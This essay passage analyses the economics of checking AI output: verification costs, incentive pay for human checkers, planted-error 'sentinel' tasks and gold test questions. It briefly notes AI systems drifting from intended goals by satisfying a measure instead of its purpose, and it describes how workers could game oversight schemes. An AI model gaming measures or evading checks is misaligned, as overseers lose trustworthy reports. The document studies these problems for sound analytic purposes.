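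Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that ten steps take no longer to check than one. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that longer chains could take longer to check, and argue that chains would still save time if each extra step added less checking time than it would need alone. That understates the problem, because the worker spends the extra time on every attempt. At a = 0.7, a step checked alone takes an average of 14.3 minutes, but a three-step chain takes longer than checking the three steps separately once each hidden step adds more than about 2.4 minutes to the check. At a = 0.9, adding 2 minutes of checking per hidden step cuts the best chain length from nine or ten steps to four or five.

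In the paper's long-run version, where firms can redesign jobs and pay for the skills each job needs, hidden steps also require no skill from anyone. This follows if the checker never has to inspect those steps. But if she has to trace a wrong total back to its source, she needs much the same knowledge of van registrations as she would to collect them herself.

### When checking limits output

In an eight-hour day, the analyst can complete about 35 three-step chains at a = 0.9. If the AI were perfect and she still checked its work, she could complete 48, because each check would still take 10 minutes. A faster AI would not help her. To go beyond 48, the firm has to hire more people, shorten the checks, cover more work with each check, or send out unchecked work.

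Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a working paper about the whole economy, argue that firms will increasingly send out unchecked work. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Their argument is that the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of verifying the result. They define the two costs as follows:

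- The cost to automate is a task's difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1, divided by the computing power and knowledge available to AI.
- The cost to verify is the checker's wage times the feedback latency, divided by her experience. Feedback latency is how long it takes for the truth about a result to come out, which may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment.

The second definition covers more than the minutes of checking in the chain model. Catalini and colleagues include waiting time because whoever approved an investment remains responsible for it until its outcome is clear. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can sometimes foresee the outcome. But if an expert checks twice as fast and earns three times as much, her check costs 50% more.

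AI can profitably do a task if automating it costs less than a person's wage. People can afford to check it if verifying costs less than a verification budget, the most anyone will pay for the check. This sorts all tasks into four groups, which the paper calls zones:

| | People can afford to check | People cannot afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a person** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
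| **A person is cheaper than AI** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The verifiable share is the share of tasks in the safe industrial zone. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can profitably do minus the share that people can afford to check.

Suppose AI can profitably do the easier half of all tasks, and people can afford to check 40% of tasks at every level of difficulty. Then 20% of all tasks are done by AI and worth checking, and 30% are done by AI and too expensive to check. The gap between the share of tasks AI can do and the share people can afford to check is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If computing power doubles, so that AI can do every task, the share done by AI and worth checking rises to 40%, the share too expensive to check rises to 60%, and the gap grows to 0.6. Further growth in computing power increases AI output but cannot raise the share worth checking.

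The gap started at 0.1, although AI was already doing 30% of tasks unchecked, because it subtracts tasks that people can check but AI cannot yet do. Catalini and colleagues note that the gap can be negative, and that risk depends on the unchecked tasks rather than the gap. In this example, the unchecked share of the AI's work stays at 60%. It would rise only if the tasks that AI took over first were unusually easy to check. Catalini and colleagues say this was true of early uses such as chat, images and short pieces of code, which people could judge in seconds.

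In the model, automation also raises the cost of checking, because people learn to check by doing the work. If the share of their time spent on work that AI can take over falls from 60% to 30%, and nothing replaces that practice, their long-run experience halves and each check costs twice as much. Practice on simulated tasks can make up the loss, but someone has to pay for that time.

### Which conclusions rest on assumptions

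Several of these results follow from the definitions. The verifiable share can never exceed the share of tasks that people can afford to check, and less experience makes checking more expensive if wages stay the same. But the paper assumes that automation gets cheaper faster than verification. Computing power appears only in the formula for the cost to automate, so more computing power can only widen the gap between the two costs. The paper takes the path of computing power, the wage and the verification budget as given, although it discusses how liability law could raise the budget.

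The model also assumes that firms send out unchecked work. AI does every task it can do more cheaply than a person, including tasks that cost too much to check. Catalini and colleagues justify this by arguing that firms face competition and that others bear part of the harm. A hospital that had to pay for every mistake might instead have a person do the task. Demirer and colleagues assume instead that every chain ends in a check. Real firms probably check some work and send out the rest unchecked, depending on what an error costs them.

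Unchecked work also isn't necessarily wrong. The paper calculates harm by multiplying the amount of unchecked output by the degree to which AI departs from what people wanted. If unchecked output grew tenfold while the rate of harmful departures fell from 5% to 0.2%, harm would fall by 60%. The model makes this unlikely by assuming that AI drifts further from people's intentions as the gap widens. The paper gives reasons for this assumption, such as AI systems learning to satisfy a measure instead of its purpose, but does not estimate how strong the drift is.

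The account of experience is also one-sided, because it assumes that people gain experience by doing tasks or practising but not by checking. An analyst who spends a year finding errors in AI reports would presumably learn something about how reports go wrong, though perhaps less than if she had written the reports herself.

### Can machines do the checking?

Computers can check work too, which is an obvious objection to Catalini and colleagues' argument. A programmer can run a thousand automated tests in the time it takes her to read one function, and a proof-checking program can confirm that each line of a formal proof follows from the lines before. Catalini and colleagues accept part of this objection. They describe a class of "easy verification", including mathematical proofs, in which a person can confirm an answer without understanding how the AI found it. But they reclassify any check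 that becomes measurable, such as a software test, as ordinary work that AI can do. This defines human checking as whatever machines can't check yet, so it is no surprise that it stays expensive, and the practical question is how much of it remains.

People still have to do some checking when they use tests and proofs. A test covers only the cases someone thought of, and Catalini and colleagues give the example of software that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw. A proof checker confirms that a proof is valid, but a person still has to check that the theorem says what she meant. In both cases, some of her effort moves from checking the result to stating precisely what would count as correct. That can save a lot of time when the same test runs on every new version of a program, but very little for a report she needs once.

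AI reviewers are more flexible, since they can read a market report as easily as a program. But they may miss the same errors that the first system made, or that other reviewers miss. Suppose an AI gets 10% of its outputs wrong, and an AI reviewer catches 80% of those errors, leaving 2%. If a firm expects a second reviewer to catch 80% of the rest, it expects 0.4% of outputs to be wrong. But if the second reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the first and catches only 20% of the rest, 1.6% of outputs are still wrong, four times as many as the firm expects.

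Catalini and colleagues expect such correlated errors to create false confidence, because the measured cost of checking falls while unnoticed errors accumulate. In their core model, however, this result depends on their assumption that the penalty for correlated errors is large. Its actual size will vary with the reviewer. It should be smaller for a reviewer that looks up the registrations in the official database, and so has evidence the first system may have lacked, than for a copy of the same model rereading the same draft.

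A reviewer that misses many errors still removes some, so it can make the output worse only by rejecting good work or by changing what people do. Suppose an analyst checks the same AI, which gets 10% of its outputs wrong, and catches 80% of the errors. That leaves 2% of outputs wrong. If she adds a reviewer that catches half of all errors, including half of those she misses, and keeps checking as well as before, the share falls to 1%. If she relies on the reviewer and stops checking, it rises to 5%.

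A firm can find out how much two reviewers' blind spots overlap by having people recheck a random sample of the outputs both approved. Telling an error rate of 0.4% from one of 1.6% takes a large sample, though. Among 500 approved outputs, the firm would expect about two errors at the lower rate and eight at the higher. Rechecking all 500 at 10 minutes each would take more than 80 hours.

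## Why pay for accuracy stops working as AI improves

A firm that can't see whether its analyst checks the AI's work can still pay her more when the results are right, but this gets more expensive as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named the problem in a 2025 working paper, *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, summarises their argument in an article that it says was partly generated by AI. As the pay needed to keep people checking rises, a firm may delay adopting the AI, use it without human checks, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

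Yin and colleagues derive the central result as a special case of a broader theorem. Under simple accuracy-based pay, the payment must grow in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate.

### What a correct answer has to pay

The simplest version of the model, which Yin and colleagues use in their experiments, sets D(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. A person who makes an effort of 0.8 finds 80% of the AI's errors, and this costs her 0.32 in arbitrary units. Assume that she is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average pay, and that she could earn nothing elsewhere. She gets a reward *R* for each correct output and nothing for a wrong one, so

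payoff = R × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2

A little more effort raises her expected reward at the rate R × p and her cost at the rate *e*. She stops where the two are equal:

R × p = e, so R = e/p

To get an effort of 0.8 from a worker, the firm must pay her 4 per correct output when the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and 80 when it is wrong 1% of the time. The effort costs her 0.32 in both cases.

| AI error rate | Reward per correct output | Expected pay at effort 0.8 | Expected pay at no effort |
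|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 3.84 | 3.20 |
| 5% | 16 | 15.84 | 15.20 |
| 1% | 80 | 79.84 | 79.20 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 799.84 | 799.20 |

In every row, checking brings her 0.64 more than not checking. As the AI improves, her checking changes the result less often, so the reward for each correct output must rise to keep that difference at 0.64. But the firm can't tell the outputs she corrected from those the AI got right by itself, so it pays the reward on both. At an error rate of 1%, nearly all of her pay is for outputs the AI got right.

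If the firm leaves the reward at 4, her effort falls as the AI improves, and the final output can get worse. When the AI is wrong 20% of the time, she finds four out of five errors, and 4% of the outputs she sends out are wrong. When the AI is wrong 12.5% of the time, she finds only half of the errors, and 6.25% of her outputs are wrong. The final error rate doesn't return to 4% until the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, when she finds one out of five errors.

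The worker in this example knows exactly how good the AI is. Qi and Wang (2026) are more optimistic about such workers in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, a larger AI system improves joint performance as long as people judge its capability correctly, but can reduce performance when they overestimate the AI. Their workers use the effort they save to complete more projects. In this example, the number of tasks is fixed, and only the worker benefits from the effort she saves. The two results are compatible, since a firm's total output can rise while the quality of each piece falls.

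### Better AI can raise the worker's rent

As long as the firm still wants the worker to check, she gains from the better AI because her rent grows with the reward. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a milder form of this effect in a model of investment firms where people and machines do different parts of a project. The firm pays its workers when the project succeeds. A better machine makes success more likely even if the worker makes no effort, so her rent rises.

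Suppose the repairman from the first section gets better parts, which raise the chance that the factory's machine gets through the month to 0.95 after careful service and 0.65 after careless service. His care still adds 0.3, so a reward of $100 still persuades him to be careful, but the owner now pays him $95 on average instead of $90. When someone checks AI output, though, better AI also reduces what her effort adds, so her reward has to rise much faster than his.

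Colliard and Zhao also consider workers who secretly decide how much to leave to the machine. These workers earn even higher rents, because the firm must pay them to do work they could hand over without being seen. But as the machine improves, the firm has less reason to discourage this, which pushes their pay back down. Colliard and Zhao predict that pay in finance will rise with AI until firms stop using the workers altogether, and they leave the prediction for others to test.

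### Spot checks and test questions

Checking every output would be expensive, so suppose a firm verifies one in ten, chosen at random, and pays only when a verified output is correct. The worker's effort now raises her chance of being paid by only a tenth as much, so at an AI error rate of 1% the reward has to rise from 80 to 800. Her expected pay per task is still 79.84, so spot checks save verification work without lowering what the firm expects to pay her.

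Data-labelling firms often make verification easier still by mixing in test questions whose correct answers they already know. When people answered every question themselves, these tests also exposed anyone who guessed. But an AI that is right 99% of the time will be right on about 99% of ordinary test questions, so a worker who forwards its answers unread will pass nearly all of them. The firm would learn more from sentinel tasks, where it knows that the AI's answer is wrong (see the next section).

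A firm could also pay workers for agreeing with each other. This can discourage checking if they see the same AI output, because two people who both forward it unread always agree. If one worker fixes an AI error and her colleague misses it, they disagree, and she loses the reward because she fixed it. Unless the colleague finds more than half of the AI's errors, she is most likely to agree with him if she doesn't check at all. Even if he finds 80% of them, the reward for agreement has to be about 133 to get her to find 80% too, compared with a reward of 80 for a correct answer.

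### Can a cleverer payment rule help?

All of these schemes pay in proportion to the number of correct outputs, or to something close to it. The firm could instead pay a bonus only if at least 99 outputs in 100 are right, or make each improvement in accuracy worth more than the last. Yin and colleagues' main theorem covers every rule in which pay depends only on which outputs were right, possibly with some randomness such as a lottery for spot checks. It requires that pay never falls below zero and never goes down because another output is correct. For a risk-neutral worker, expected pay must then be at least

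C × log(1/p)

where *C* depends on the effort the firm wants but not on *p*. For pay proportional to accuracy, the bound is a different constant divided by *p*.

The proof can be shown on a graph of expected pay against accuracy. Any accuracy-based rule gives a curve on this graph, because once the worker has chosen her effort, her accuracy alone determines the odds of each possible set of results, and therefore her expected pay. More effort moves her to the right along the curve. When the AI is wrong with probability *p*, full effort can raise her accuracy by at most *p*, so the curve must be steep enough over that distance to make the effort worthwhile. Halving *p* halves the distance and so doubles the required slope.

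Next, the proof requires one rule to work at every AI error rate. The curve must therefore be steep enough at each level of accuracy on the way to 100%, and steeper as it gets closer. Adding up these slopes gives the total height of the curve and produces the logarithm. A straight line costs more because it must be as steep everywhere as it needs to be at the end.

The two bounds differ enormously. For an effort of 0.8 in the simple example, *C* is 0.16, so each tenfold cut in AI errors adds about 0.37 to the general minimum pay. That minimum is 0.74 at one error in a hundred and 2.2 at one in a million, while pay proportional to accuracy would have to be about 80 and 800,000. The general minimum grows without bound, but slowly enough that a firm could easily afford it.

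Whether it could get anywhere near the minimum depends on the number of tasks, which the proof holds fixed. Expected pay is then a polynomial in accuracy, meaning a sum of a limited number of powers, and such a curve can't keep getting steeper all the way to 100%. So with a fixed number of tasks and any cap on pay, a single rule must stop working once AI errors become rare enough, and the firm has to write a new one.

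The paper doesn't pursue this, but the cost of writing a new rule each time follows from the same setup. For *n* tasks and a risk-neutral worker who makes the same effort on all of them, the lowest possible pay per task in the simple example is

e × accuracy/(n × p)

This again grows like 1/p if *n* stays fixed, even with the best possible rule for each error rate, but it barely grows if *n* increases in proportion to 1/p.

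### Paying for a whole batch

For small enough batches, a firm reaches this lowest pay by paying one bonus if the whole batch is right. With 100 tasks and an AI error rate of 1%, a worker who checks at an effort of 0.8 gets the whole batch right 82% of the time, compared with 37% for one who doesn't check. A bonus of about 97.5 is enough to make an effort of 0.8 the worker's best choice. The firm then pays 79.84 on average for all 100 tasks, the same as it paid before for a single task.

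| AI error rate | Tasks per batch | Expected pay per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 79.84 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.80 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8.00 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.80 |

Economists knew about this effect long before anyone applied it to AI. *Limited-Liability and Incentive Contracting with Multiple Projects* (Laux, 2001) showed that giving several projects to one manager relaxes the limited-liability constraint, because the firm can make her reward for one project depend on the others. But Laux also found that firms may overload managers with work and induce more effort than is efficient.

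*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how many judgements a company must monitor from an annotator who compares AI answers before a simple contract does nearly as well as watching her work. The company's shortfall shrinks at best in proportion to 1/(n × I), where *n* is the number of monitored judgements and *I* measures how much each one reveals about the quality of her work. The annotators in the paper don't correct AI errors, but the same measure applied to the checking model is roughly p/(1 − e). If the AI makes half as many errors, each task therefore reveals half as much about a person's effort, and the firm needs twice as many tasks to learn the same amount.

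Large batches have practical problems. Verifying a thousand market figures may cost the firm far more than the bonus. A worker who checked well throughout would still lose the bonus nearly one time in five. At ten minutes a task, a batch of 1,000 takes about four weeks of full-time work, and if she realises in the first week that she let an error through, she has no reason to check for the remaining three weeks. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If the AI misreads a category and gets forty figures wrong in the same way, the firm learns little more about her from the batch than it would from a single task.

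### What fines would change

The theorem also depends on limited liability, which rules out fines. The following calculation extends Yin and colleagues' example and is not in their paper. Suppose the firm pays a fixed wage and charges the worker a fine *F* for each wrong output. Her payoff is

wage − F × p(1 − e) − e²/2

and she again chooses the effort at which F × p = e. An effort of 0.8 at an AI error rate of 1% therefore takes a fine of 80, the same figure as the reward. But she pays it only if the AI makes an error and she misses it, which happens in one task out of 500, so her expected fine is only 0.16. A wage of 0.48 covers that and her effort cost of 0.32. The firm's net cost is 0.32 per task, compared with 79.84 when it pays rewards.

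Whether the firm rewards correct output or fines errors, the worker is 80 better off when her output is right than when it is wrong. The firm that uses rewards pays the 80 in 499 tasks out of 500, while the firm that uses fines collects it in the remaining one. Incentive collapse therefore depends on workers being unable to pay fines.

Many workers have something to lose. If a consultant's other options are worth 100 per task in these units, the firm must pay her about that much, and it can put 80 of it at risk without paying any rent. A firm can also deduct fines from wages it has not yet paid. Suppose it sets aside 320 for every 500 tasks and deducts 80 for each error until nothing is left. The worker's best effort is then about 0.78, and her average pay is about 0.47 per task. Her pay never falls below zero, so this doesn't contradict the theorem. The scheme works because the firm pools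 500 tasks, as it did with the bonus for a whole batch.

Workers who dislike risk make all of this more expensive. For them, the minimum in Yin and colleagues' theorem rises faster than the logarithm, and it grows with the logarithm's square if the value of money to a worker is proportional to the square root of the amount. With fines, the extra pay a worker would want for taking on risk depends largely on how many tasks she does. Someone who checks 10,000 outputs a year at an effort of 0.8 would expect to pay 1,600 in fines, give or take about 360, out of wages of 4,800. Someone who signs off five building designs a year will most likely pay nothing, but a single missed error could cost her far more than she earns from all five, so she would want a good deal of extra pay to accept that risk.

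Fines are also hard to defend as fair. The worker pays for an error that the AI made, and the firm probably chose the AI. If half the staff check at an effort of 0.8 and the other half don't check at all, one fine in six falls on someone who did check. A firm that kept the fines would gain a little from each error it fined. People sometimes face penalties for AI errors they failed to catch, as a later section describes, but most firms can't base a pay scheme on such penalties.

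### When people can tell where the AI fails

So far, the AI has been equally likely to fail on every task. The Wharton article recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time overall, but all of its errors fall in one recognisable tenth of the tasks, where it is wrong 10% of the time. The firm needs checking only on those tasks, and by the formula a reward of 8 is enough. This cuts its average payment across all tasks from 79.84 to 0.78, because it pays a tenth as much on a tenth as many tasks.

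If only the worker can recognise the risky tasks, the firm has to offer the reward of 8 on every task. It then pays 7.98 per task, which is still a tenth of the original amount. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* summarises a discussion in which Cachon calls recognising such tasks a third skill, alongside reviewing AI output and fixing it. He also says that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will help. In the simple model, halving the cost of checking halves the reward needed, just offsetting one halving of the AI error rate.

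### When is checking worth buying?

Incentive collapse is about sustaining a fixed effort, but a firm may have no reason to want a fixed effort when its AI gets better. Suppose each wrong output costs the firm *L*. Checking at effort *e* avoids a loss of p × e × L on average and costs the worker e²/2. Counting both sides, the best effort is

e = p × L

up to the maximum of 1. (This calculation, too, is an extension of the example and not part of the paper.) At an AI error rate of 1%, an effort of 0.8 is worthwhile only if an error costs about 80, which is 250 times the cost of the effort itself.

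If an error costs 4, the best effort is 0.8 when the AI fails 20% of the time, but only 0.04 when it fails 1% of the time. Keeping effort at 0.8 would then cost the worker 0.32 per task to avoid an expected loss of 0.032. In a case like this, people are right to check less as the AI improves, and a firm that pays them to keep checking as much is wasting its money.

The trouble begins when errors are expensive enough to justify checking but not expensive enough to justify the rent. Under a reward for each correct output, the firm's expected payment for effort *e* is e(1 − p)/p + e². It will buy more effort only as long as the loss avoided rises faster than this payment, so it wants an effort of 0.8 only if an error costs

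L = [(1 − p)/p + 1.6]/p

| AI error rate | Cost per error that justifies effort 0.8 | Cost per error at which the firm will pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 28 |
| 5% | 16 | 412 |
| 1% | 80 | 10,060 |

When the cost of an error falls between the values in the last two columns, checking is worth more than it costs, but the firm buys less of it than it should, and often none. This range widens quickly as the AI improves. Pooling tasks into batches narrows it. If the AI's error rate is 1% and the firm pays for perfect batches of 100, it will pay for an effort of 0.8 once an error costs about 101, not counting the cost of verifying the batch.

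If an error costs 1,000 and the AI is wrong 1% of the time, an unchecked task loses the firm 10 on average. Full checking would prevent that loss for an effort worth 0.5. But without pooling or fines, the firm would have to pay 100 per task to get the worker to check fully, so the firm is better off accepting the errors. Colliard and Zhao find a similar loss in their model of finance. When the machine is good enough, a firm can offer its investors more by dropping the worker and saving her rent, even though the project as a whole then produces less.

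## Planted errors as a way to pay for checking

Paying workers for accuracy gets expensive because nearly all of the money rewards outputs that the AI got right by itself. Yin and colleagues propose that the firm instead mix a few AI answers it knows are wrong in with the ordinary ones, and pay the worker a bonus for each planted error she corrects. In their model, these sentinel tasks keep workers checking just as hard however accurate the AI becomes.

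### How the bonus works

Before each task, the firm in effect tosses a weighted coin. With probability ρ (the Greek letter rho), the task is a sentinel, so the worker sees a wrong AI answer and the firm has the right one on file. Otherwise she sees whatever the AI produced. She knows ρ and the bonus *b*, but she can't tell which kind of task is in front of her when she decides how hard to check. Apart from the bonus, she gets a fixed fee, so

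payoff = fee + ρ × b × D(e) − c(e)

The AI error rate *p* does not appear in this formula. It still affects the quality of her output, but catching one of the AI's own errors earns her nothing, so it makes no difference to her how often they occur. She raises her effort until a little more would cost her as much as it adds to her expected bonus. In the simple example, where D(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, this happens when

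e = ρ × b

If one task in twenty is a sentinel (ρ = 0.05), the firm must offer a bonus of 16 per corrected sentinel to induce an effort of 0.8. She corrects 80% of the sentinels, so the firm pays an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 16 = 0.64 per task. Half of that covers her effort cost of 0.32, and the other half is rent. Preparing the sentinels adds another 0.10 per task if each costs 2.

The table compares this with a reward for every correct output, again at an effort of 0.8. The last two columns extend the earlier calculation of how much an error must cost before the firm will pay for that effort. They leave out the fee and the cost of making sentinels.

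| AI error rate | Expected pay, reward for accuracy | Expected pay, sentinels | Cost per error at which the firm pays, reward for accuracy | Cost per error at which the firm pays, sentinels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.84 | 0.64 | 28 | 8 |
| 5% | 15.84 | 0.64 | 412 | 32 |
| 1% | 79.84 | 0.64 | 10,060 | 160 |

At an error rate of 1%, the effort is worth what it costs the worker once an error costs 80, so the firm still buys somewhat less checking than it should. The gap is far smaller than before. But sentinels don't make checking more valuable, so the firm should still accept errors that cost little.

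The firm gets this result only if it restricts the bonus to sentinels. If it planted the same errors in the work of an AI that is wrong 1% of the time but still rewarded every correct output, about 6% of the answers the worker sees would be wrong, and the firm would have to pay about 13.3 per task. That is a sixth of what it paid without planted errors, but 20 times what it pays when it gives the bonus only for sentinels.

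For a risk-neutral worker, only the product of ρ and *b* matters. The firm could plant an error in one task in a hundred and pay 80 for catching it, or in one task in five and pay 4, and the expected bonus would be 0.64 per task either way. Workers who dislike risk respond less to rare, large bonuses. If a bonus is worth the square root of its amount to the worker, inducing an effort of 0.8 costs the firm 2.56 per task when one task in five has a planted error, and 10.24 when one in twenty does.

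A small bonus may also fail to get a worker to check at all. In the simple example, the first bit of checking costs almost nothing. In Huang and colleagues' model, it costs 1 per unit of effort, and each unit raises the poor checker's chance of finding an error by only 0.2. She would check for the sentinels alone only if ρ × b were above 5, which at one sentinel in twenty means a bonus of more than 100.

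Sentinels also help a manager find out whether the analyst checks at all. One corrected sentinel would show that the analyst does some checking, because someone who checks nothing never corrects an error. The manager learns almost nothing from one correct output. He would learn as much from a missed sentinel as from a wrong output, without having to wait for the AI to make a mistake.

### Making errors that workers can't recognise

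Yin and colleagues describe two ways to make sentinels. One is to reuse a past case in which the AI made a mistake that someone later corrected. Workers can't recognise such a case by its style, because the mistake is the AI's own. But a good AI makes few mistakes. At an error rate of 1%, a hundred tasks produce one genuine error while the firm needs five sentinels, so it would have to use each error about five times even if it found them all. At 0.1%, that rises to about fifty times. Errors that nobody has caught can't become sentinels, so the collection will tend to leave out those that are hardest to find.

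The firm can also make as many sentinels as it wants by altering AI answers. The altered answers have to look like mistakes the AI would make. With numbers, the size of the change is hard to choose. If the firm changes 41,200 van registrations to 41,300, a careful analyst may reasonably accept the figure, but anyone would notice a change to 4,120,000. Yin and colleagues argue that planted errors needn't perfectly match the AI's own in work such as proofreading, where finding an error takes much more effort than fixing it. An easily fixed error is still useful there if the worker has to read the text carefully to find it. They suggest mixing altered answers with past mistakes.

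If the worker can recognise every sentinel before she starts checking, the scheme fails completely, because she corrects the sentinels, collects 0.80 per task and forwards everything else unread. If she can spot only half of them at a glance, 2.6% of the remaining tasks are sentinels, and her effort on those remaining tasks falls from 0.8 to 0.41. She then corrects 71% of the planted errors but only 41% of the real ones, and the firm still pays her 0.56 per task. A firm that uses recognisable sentinels will therefore overestimate how well its staff check.

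### The scheme applied to data labelling

Yin and colleagues apply their scheme to a firm that wants an average over a large set of data, such as the share of customer comments that are favourable. An AI labels every comment, workers check a sample of the labels, and the firm uses their corrections to adjust the AI's average. The method builds on active statistical inference, which Zrnic and Candès proposed in 2024. If π is the probability that the firm sends a comment to a worker, each correction on an ordinary task counts with the weight

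weight = 1/(π × (1 − ρ) × D(e))

Suppose the AI marks 600 of 1,000 comments as favourable. The firm sends one comment in five to workers, one task in twenty is a sentinel, and workers find 80% of the errors. Each correction therefore represents 1/(0.2 × 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 6.6 errors in the full set. The three factors account for the comments workers don't see, the sentinels the firm discards, and the errors workers miss. If workers change 12 labels from favourable to unfavourable and 4 the other way, the net change of 8 becomes about 53, and the firm's estimate falls from 60% to 54.7%.

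This works only if the firm knows what share of errors its workers miss. If workers actually find half of the errors, each correction should count for 10.5, and the estimate should be about 51.6%. The firm could estimate the detection rate from its sentinels, provided that workers find planted and real errors equally often.

The firm also chooses which comments to send. The best rule makes the probability of sending a comment proportional to the square root of the AI's expected squared error, so a comment with four times the expected squared error goes to a worker twice as often. For a given ρ, the best bonus in the simple example makes the expected bonus equal to the fixed fee. With a fee of 0.64, this again gives a bonus of 16 and effort of 0.8. If the firm could also choose ρ, it would do best under these formulas by making sentinels ever rarer and bonuses ever larger, because every sentinel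 uses up a label the firm has paid for. If workers dislike risk, the firm would stop well short of that extreme.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on two main data sets. With a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US election, they estimated how many people approved of Biden's and Trump's post-election messages. With a set of proteins, they estimated how strongly a chemical modification is associated with a loosely structured region of the protein. They compared their method with three others that paid for an effort of 0.8 without sentinels. For equally narrow confidence intervals, their method cost about 80% less on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data.

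The experiments used simulated workers and data that already contained the true labels. Each simulated worker corrected an AI error with a probability equal to the effort that the model predicts, so the savings show what the scheme would achieve if people behaved as the model predicts. Two further runs tested weaker responses. In one, workers thought an ordinary task was only 80% as likely to be a sentinel as the firm intended, and in the other, they put in between a quarter and three-quarters of the predicted effort. The method still produced narrower intervals than the alternatives, but those intervals are of little use if the firm has the detection rate wrong.

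The size of the savings is also uncertain. The paper's algorithm counts the fee and the cost of sentinels but leaves out the expected bonus, which the paper's budget formula includes. At the recommended level, the bonus is almost half of the true cost per label. If the simulations also left it out, including it would reduce the savings to roughly 60% and 40%.

A more serious problem is that with yes-or-no labels like those in the survey, a worker can correct every sentinel by reversing every AI label without reading anything. With a bonus of 16 on one task in twenty, she earns 0.80 per task for no effort, while an honest checker is left with 0.32 after her effort cost. Nearly all of the reverser's other labels will be wrong, but her pay doesn't depend on them. The model rules out this strategy by assuming that a worker either corrects a real error or leaves the AI's answer alone. A firm could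 deal with it by also including AI answers it knows are right and withholding the bonus from anyone who changes them.

### Test questions in crowdsourced labelling

Data-labelling firms already use test questions, often called gold questions. In *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale*, Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2013) describe them as a common way to measure workers' performance in industry, and look for ways to produce them automatically. Like sentinels, gold questions depend on workers not knowing which tasks are the tests.

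That is hard to guarantee when tests are scarce. An expert usually has to write the answers to gold questions, so a job has few of them and each one goes to many workers, while an ordinary question goes to only a few. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, show how workers could exploit this together. They designed a browser plug-in that turns each question into a short code and sends it to a shared server. The plug-in marks questions that appear unusually often, since these are probably gold.

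Checco and colleagues replayed the logs of real jobs, assuming that every worker used the plug-in and spent time only on marked questions. In one job, the workers needed a fifth of the original time once the server had enough data, at least when gold questions were few or ordinary questions needed few answers. In a larger job of 13,371 questions, they needed half the time. In both jobs, their average accuracy stayed above 70%, the platform's cutoff for rejecting workers. But if only a tenth of the workers had used the plug-in, they would have saved almost no time.

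A firm that reuses past AI mistakes as sentinels is open to the same attack. It can also make its sentinels predictable by placing them too regularly. One of the jobs in the study showed ten questions per page, of which exactly one was gold. If that one were a planted error, a worker who found it in the third question would have no reason to check the remaining seven. If the firm instead decides randomly and independently for each task whether to plant an error, finding one sentinel doesn't help her predict the next.

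The same researchers then ran an experiment in which they recruited 244 workers to judge whether customer reviews of shoes and clothes mentioned a problem with size or fit. Each page had five questions, one of them gold. Some workers saw every gold question marked, some saw unreliable marks, and a control group saw no marks.

Workers with reliable marks spent more time on the gold questions but were no less accurate on the other four, which they should have neglected if they cared only about pay and effort. Their average accuracy per page was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% in the control group, and their total time wasn't significantly different. Workers with unreliable marks performed about as well as the control group.

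This is some evidence that real workers are more conscientious than the ones in the model. But the employer had supplied the plug-in, so the workers knew that the employer knew which questions were marked. They also had no AI answers to submit. Unlike guessing, forwarding a good AI's output leaves hardly any wrong answers for the employer to notice, so the temptation to neglect ordinary questions is stronger in AI-assisted work, and Checco and colleagues didn't test this stronger temptation.

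Known answers can also be useful when workers can see them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* examines work such as drawing boxes around the objects in a picture, where some pictures need many more boxes than others. Showing workers examples with known answers made their boxes 7% more accurate. Such examples can teach people what careful work looks like, but an employer can't use them to tell whether anyone checked the next picture.

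### False threats at airport checkpoints

Airports have planted errors for more than two decades. The method, called threat image projection, adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The computer records whether the screener spots it and gives feedback. When the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced its system, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that officials hoped it would make baggage screeners more diligent.

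Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that, at many airports, EU rules require screeners who detect too few false threats to train more and pass a test before they resume work. These screeners are avoiding a penalty rather than earning a bonus, and a penalty can be much cheaper for the employer. In the simple example, a penalty of 16 for each missed sentinel would produce the same effort of 0.8 as a bonus of 16 for each corrected one. The worker would expect to lose 0.16 per task, and a fee of 0.48 would cover both that loss and the cost of her effort.

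Projecting false threats also makes threats more common, which helps because people tend to miss things they rarely see. Planting errors in AI work would have the same effect. If an AI makes errors in 1% of tasks, planting an error in one task in twenty raises the share of tasks with something to find from 1% to about 6%.

At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners detected 88% of the false threats. This doesn't mean that they would detect 88% of real ones. The researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and corrected the results because they had oversampled images that screeners had missed. About a third of the images looked wrong in some way. Some showed a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or hung at an odd angle, and others showed a weapon where no attacker would put it, such as on top of a small purse. Of the images with loose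 items in a tray, 65% looked wrong, compared with 8% of those with bags.

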